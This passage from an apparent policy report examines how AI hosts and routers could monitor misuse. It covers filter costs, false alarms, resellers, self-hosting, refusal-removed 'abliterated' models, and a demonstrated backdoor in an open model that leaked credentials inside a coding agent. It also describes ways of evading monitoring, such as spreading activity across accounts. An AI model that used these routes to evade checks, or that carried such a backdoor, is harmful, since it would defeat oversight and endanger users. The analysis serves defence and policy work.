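Companies can also warn each other. A host that catches an attacker behind a router could report the code that identifies the user, and the router could find the account and stop it from trying the same thing elsewhere. OpenRouter's terms allow it to suspend access to a model when the provider asks. But such warnings depend on the host looking for misuse and reporting it. American companies must report child sexual abuse material to a national centre, but the policies of the three companies in the table do not commit them to similar reports about hacking.

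### The cost of reading cheap tokens

Low token prices leave hosts little money for monitoring. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* calls Llama Guard, Meta's filter model, "rather large" and says that running it at scale with little delay is a challenge, even for a company with many chips of its own.

Suppose a filter model costs $0.02 per million tokens. At OpenRouter's November average of $0.14 per million, an agent request of 86,200 tokens brings in about 1.2 cents. Filtering the whole request costs 0.17 cents, or 14% of that income. Filtering only the text added since the last request, about a tenth of the tokens for an average agent, would reduce the cost to about 1.4% of income, but the filter might miss a plan that only makes sense with the earlier text.

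The cheapest host of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash charges $0.0064 per million tokens. Running a filter over all the text would cost that host three times what the customer pays, and filtering only the new text would still take almost a third of its income. A host that competes on price therefore has a strong reason to skip the filter unless its rivals have to run one too.

### A day of false alarms

Human review costs far more. Take a host that answers 10 million agent requests a day at the same average price, for a daily income of about $121,000. Assume the following:

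- One request in 100,000 is part of serious misuse, which makes 100 a day.
- The filter catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of all other requests.
- A reviewer costs $30 an hour and needs five minutes per flag.

These numbers are invented, because hosts do not publish such error rates for hacking or biology. In this example, the filter flags 80 requests that are misuse and about 50,000 that are not, so roughly one flag in 626 is correct. Reviewing every flag would take more than 500 people and cost $125,000 a day, slightly more than the host's whole income.

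A second filter makes this practical. Suppose a larger model reads only the flagged requests and passes on 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms.

| | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Review cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 80 | 50,000 | 0.16% | $125,000 |
| Two filters | 72 | 500 | 13% | $1,430 |

At $1 per million tokens, the second filter would cost about $4,300 a day. Six reviewers could handle the remaining flags, though seven out of eight would still be wrong. The host would miss 28 of the 100 real cases.

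The calculation probably overstates the second filter's accuracy. It assumes that harmless requests wrongly flagged by the first filter are no more likely than other harmless requests to be wrongly flagged by the second. But a security company's requests look like attacks to both filters, and they would make up a large part of the 50,000.

A host can easily tell this attacker from an innocent customer by counting flags across each account. An innocent customer who sends 1,000 requests would get about five false flags from the first filter, while an attacker who hides 50 harmful requests among 1,000 would get about 45. But the security company would stand out just as much as the attacker, so the host needs another way to distinguish them. If it verifies security companies in advance, reviewers can focus on the other accounts.

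### Activity that monitoring misses

A customer can hide a pattern of activity by spreading it over many accounts or hosts, because each company then sees only a small part. A router can see the requests it sends to different hosts, but not those that go through competing routers or directly to hosts. OpenRouter's ban on multiple accounts is hard to enforce when customers have given only an email address. Better identity checks and shared reports between hosts would help.

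Unofficial resellers are a more organised way around the rules. They buy or register many accounts and sell access to the pool, typically at 70% to 90% below the official subscription price. Okta found more than half a dozen of them on underground forums and messaging services. One charged 5% to 15% of the official price for Claude models and said it used accounts with free credits from Amazon. A mistake in its setup revealed that it had 881 registered users. The model provider sees only the reseller's accounts, and one customer's requests may be spread over dozens of them and mixed with other customers' requests.

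Resellers can also cheat their customers by reading every prompt, selling the prompts, or passing off a cheaper model as the one they advertised. Okta does not measure how often this happens. The closest measurement is the 2024 test of Llama services by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, but it covered ordinary hosts, and the differences it found may have come from quantization or setup errors rather than fraud.

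The resellers Okta describes mostly sell closed models, where a large discount is worth having. A reseller of open-weight models has less to offer because the tokens are already cheap, but it could still sell anonymity. Many of the services Okta looked at accept cryptocurrency and ask for no personal information.

Okta recommends that AI companies require a passkey, a sign-in credential tied to a device, because fraudsters can't easily create thousands of them. It has not yet seen passkeys used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. Okta sells this kind of product, but automated sign-up fraud is a real problem. Okta logged more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts at one AI video company, from only 251 internet addresses.

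Self-hosting avoids text filters altogether, and a serious attacker can afford it. The company that rents out the chips still has a record of the customer and the payment, but it does not normally see the prompts. Together AI sells both tokens and clusters of chips, so it can see the prompts of customers who buy tokens but not normally those of customers who rent clusters.

### Altered copies on distribution sites

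People who run a model themselves can choose a version that doesn't refuse requests. Hugging Face can delete such versions, or let their publishers require users to accept conditions before downloading them. But it has long hosted models that their makers advertise as "uncensored" or "abliterated" (modified to remove refusals). Some of the users are security teams doing legitimate work that ordinary models refuse to help with.

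Stricter rules at Hugging Face would make these copies harder to find but do little else, because anyone can post the files elsewhere and new copies are easy to make. Microsoft and Nvidia came to a similar view in joint guidance for businesses. They wrote that a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, according to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026).

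Altered copies also endanger the people who download them. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model, using a public dataset and a rented chip. When the model ran inside a coding agent and encountered the backdoor's trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu showed that small changes to the built-in memory of some newer models can also plant a lasting backdoor.

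Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file is the one its developer published. They warn that no amount of testing can replace this check, because tests show only how a model behaves. A signature works well for someone who wants the original GLM-5.3, but it is little help to someone who wants a stranger's altered version, since it can prove only that the stranger published it.

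### Who such controls could deter

Controls at hosts and routers would work best against people who act on impulse or have little technical skill. A host that investigates should be able to identify someone who asks for malware through an account in their own name, paid for with their own card. Most impulsive or unskilled users will not rent eight H200s to get around a block, though some could make do with a smaller model on a laptop.

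The controls could also reduce fraud that depends on thin margins. A scammer who spends $28 on tokens to earn $100 might give up if a host closed the account every few days and each new one required an official ID. The scammer could keep going by buying access from a reseller, but would risk losing the money or the prompts.

A ransomware group that earns $165,000 from a successful attack can afford its own machine, and a government certainly can, so filters at hosts would barely slow either. Identity checks on people who rent chips might catch a careless group, and the records could help investigators after an attack.

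Biological misuse needs few tokens and leaves no unusual pattern of activity, so a host would have to recognise it from the text, perhaps from a few requests among thousands of biology students' requests. A filter that could do this would matter most against someone who needs the largest models' help and does not know how to run one alone.
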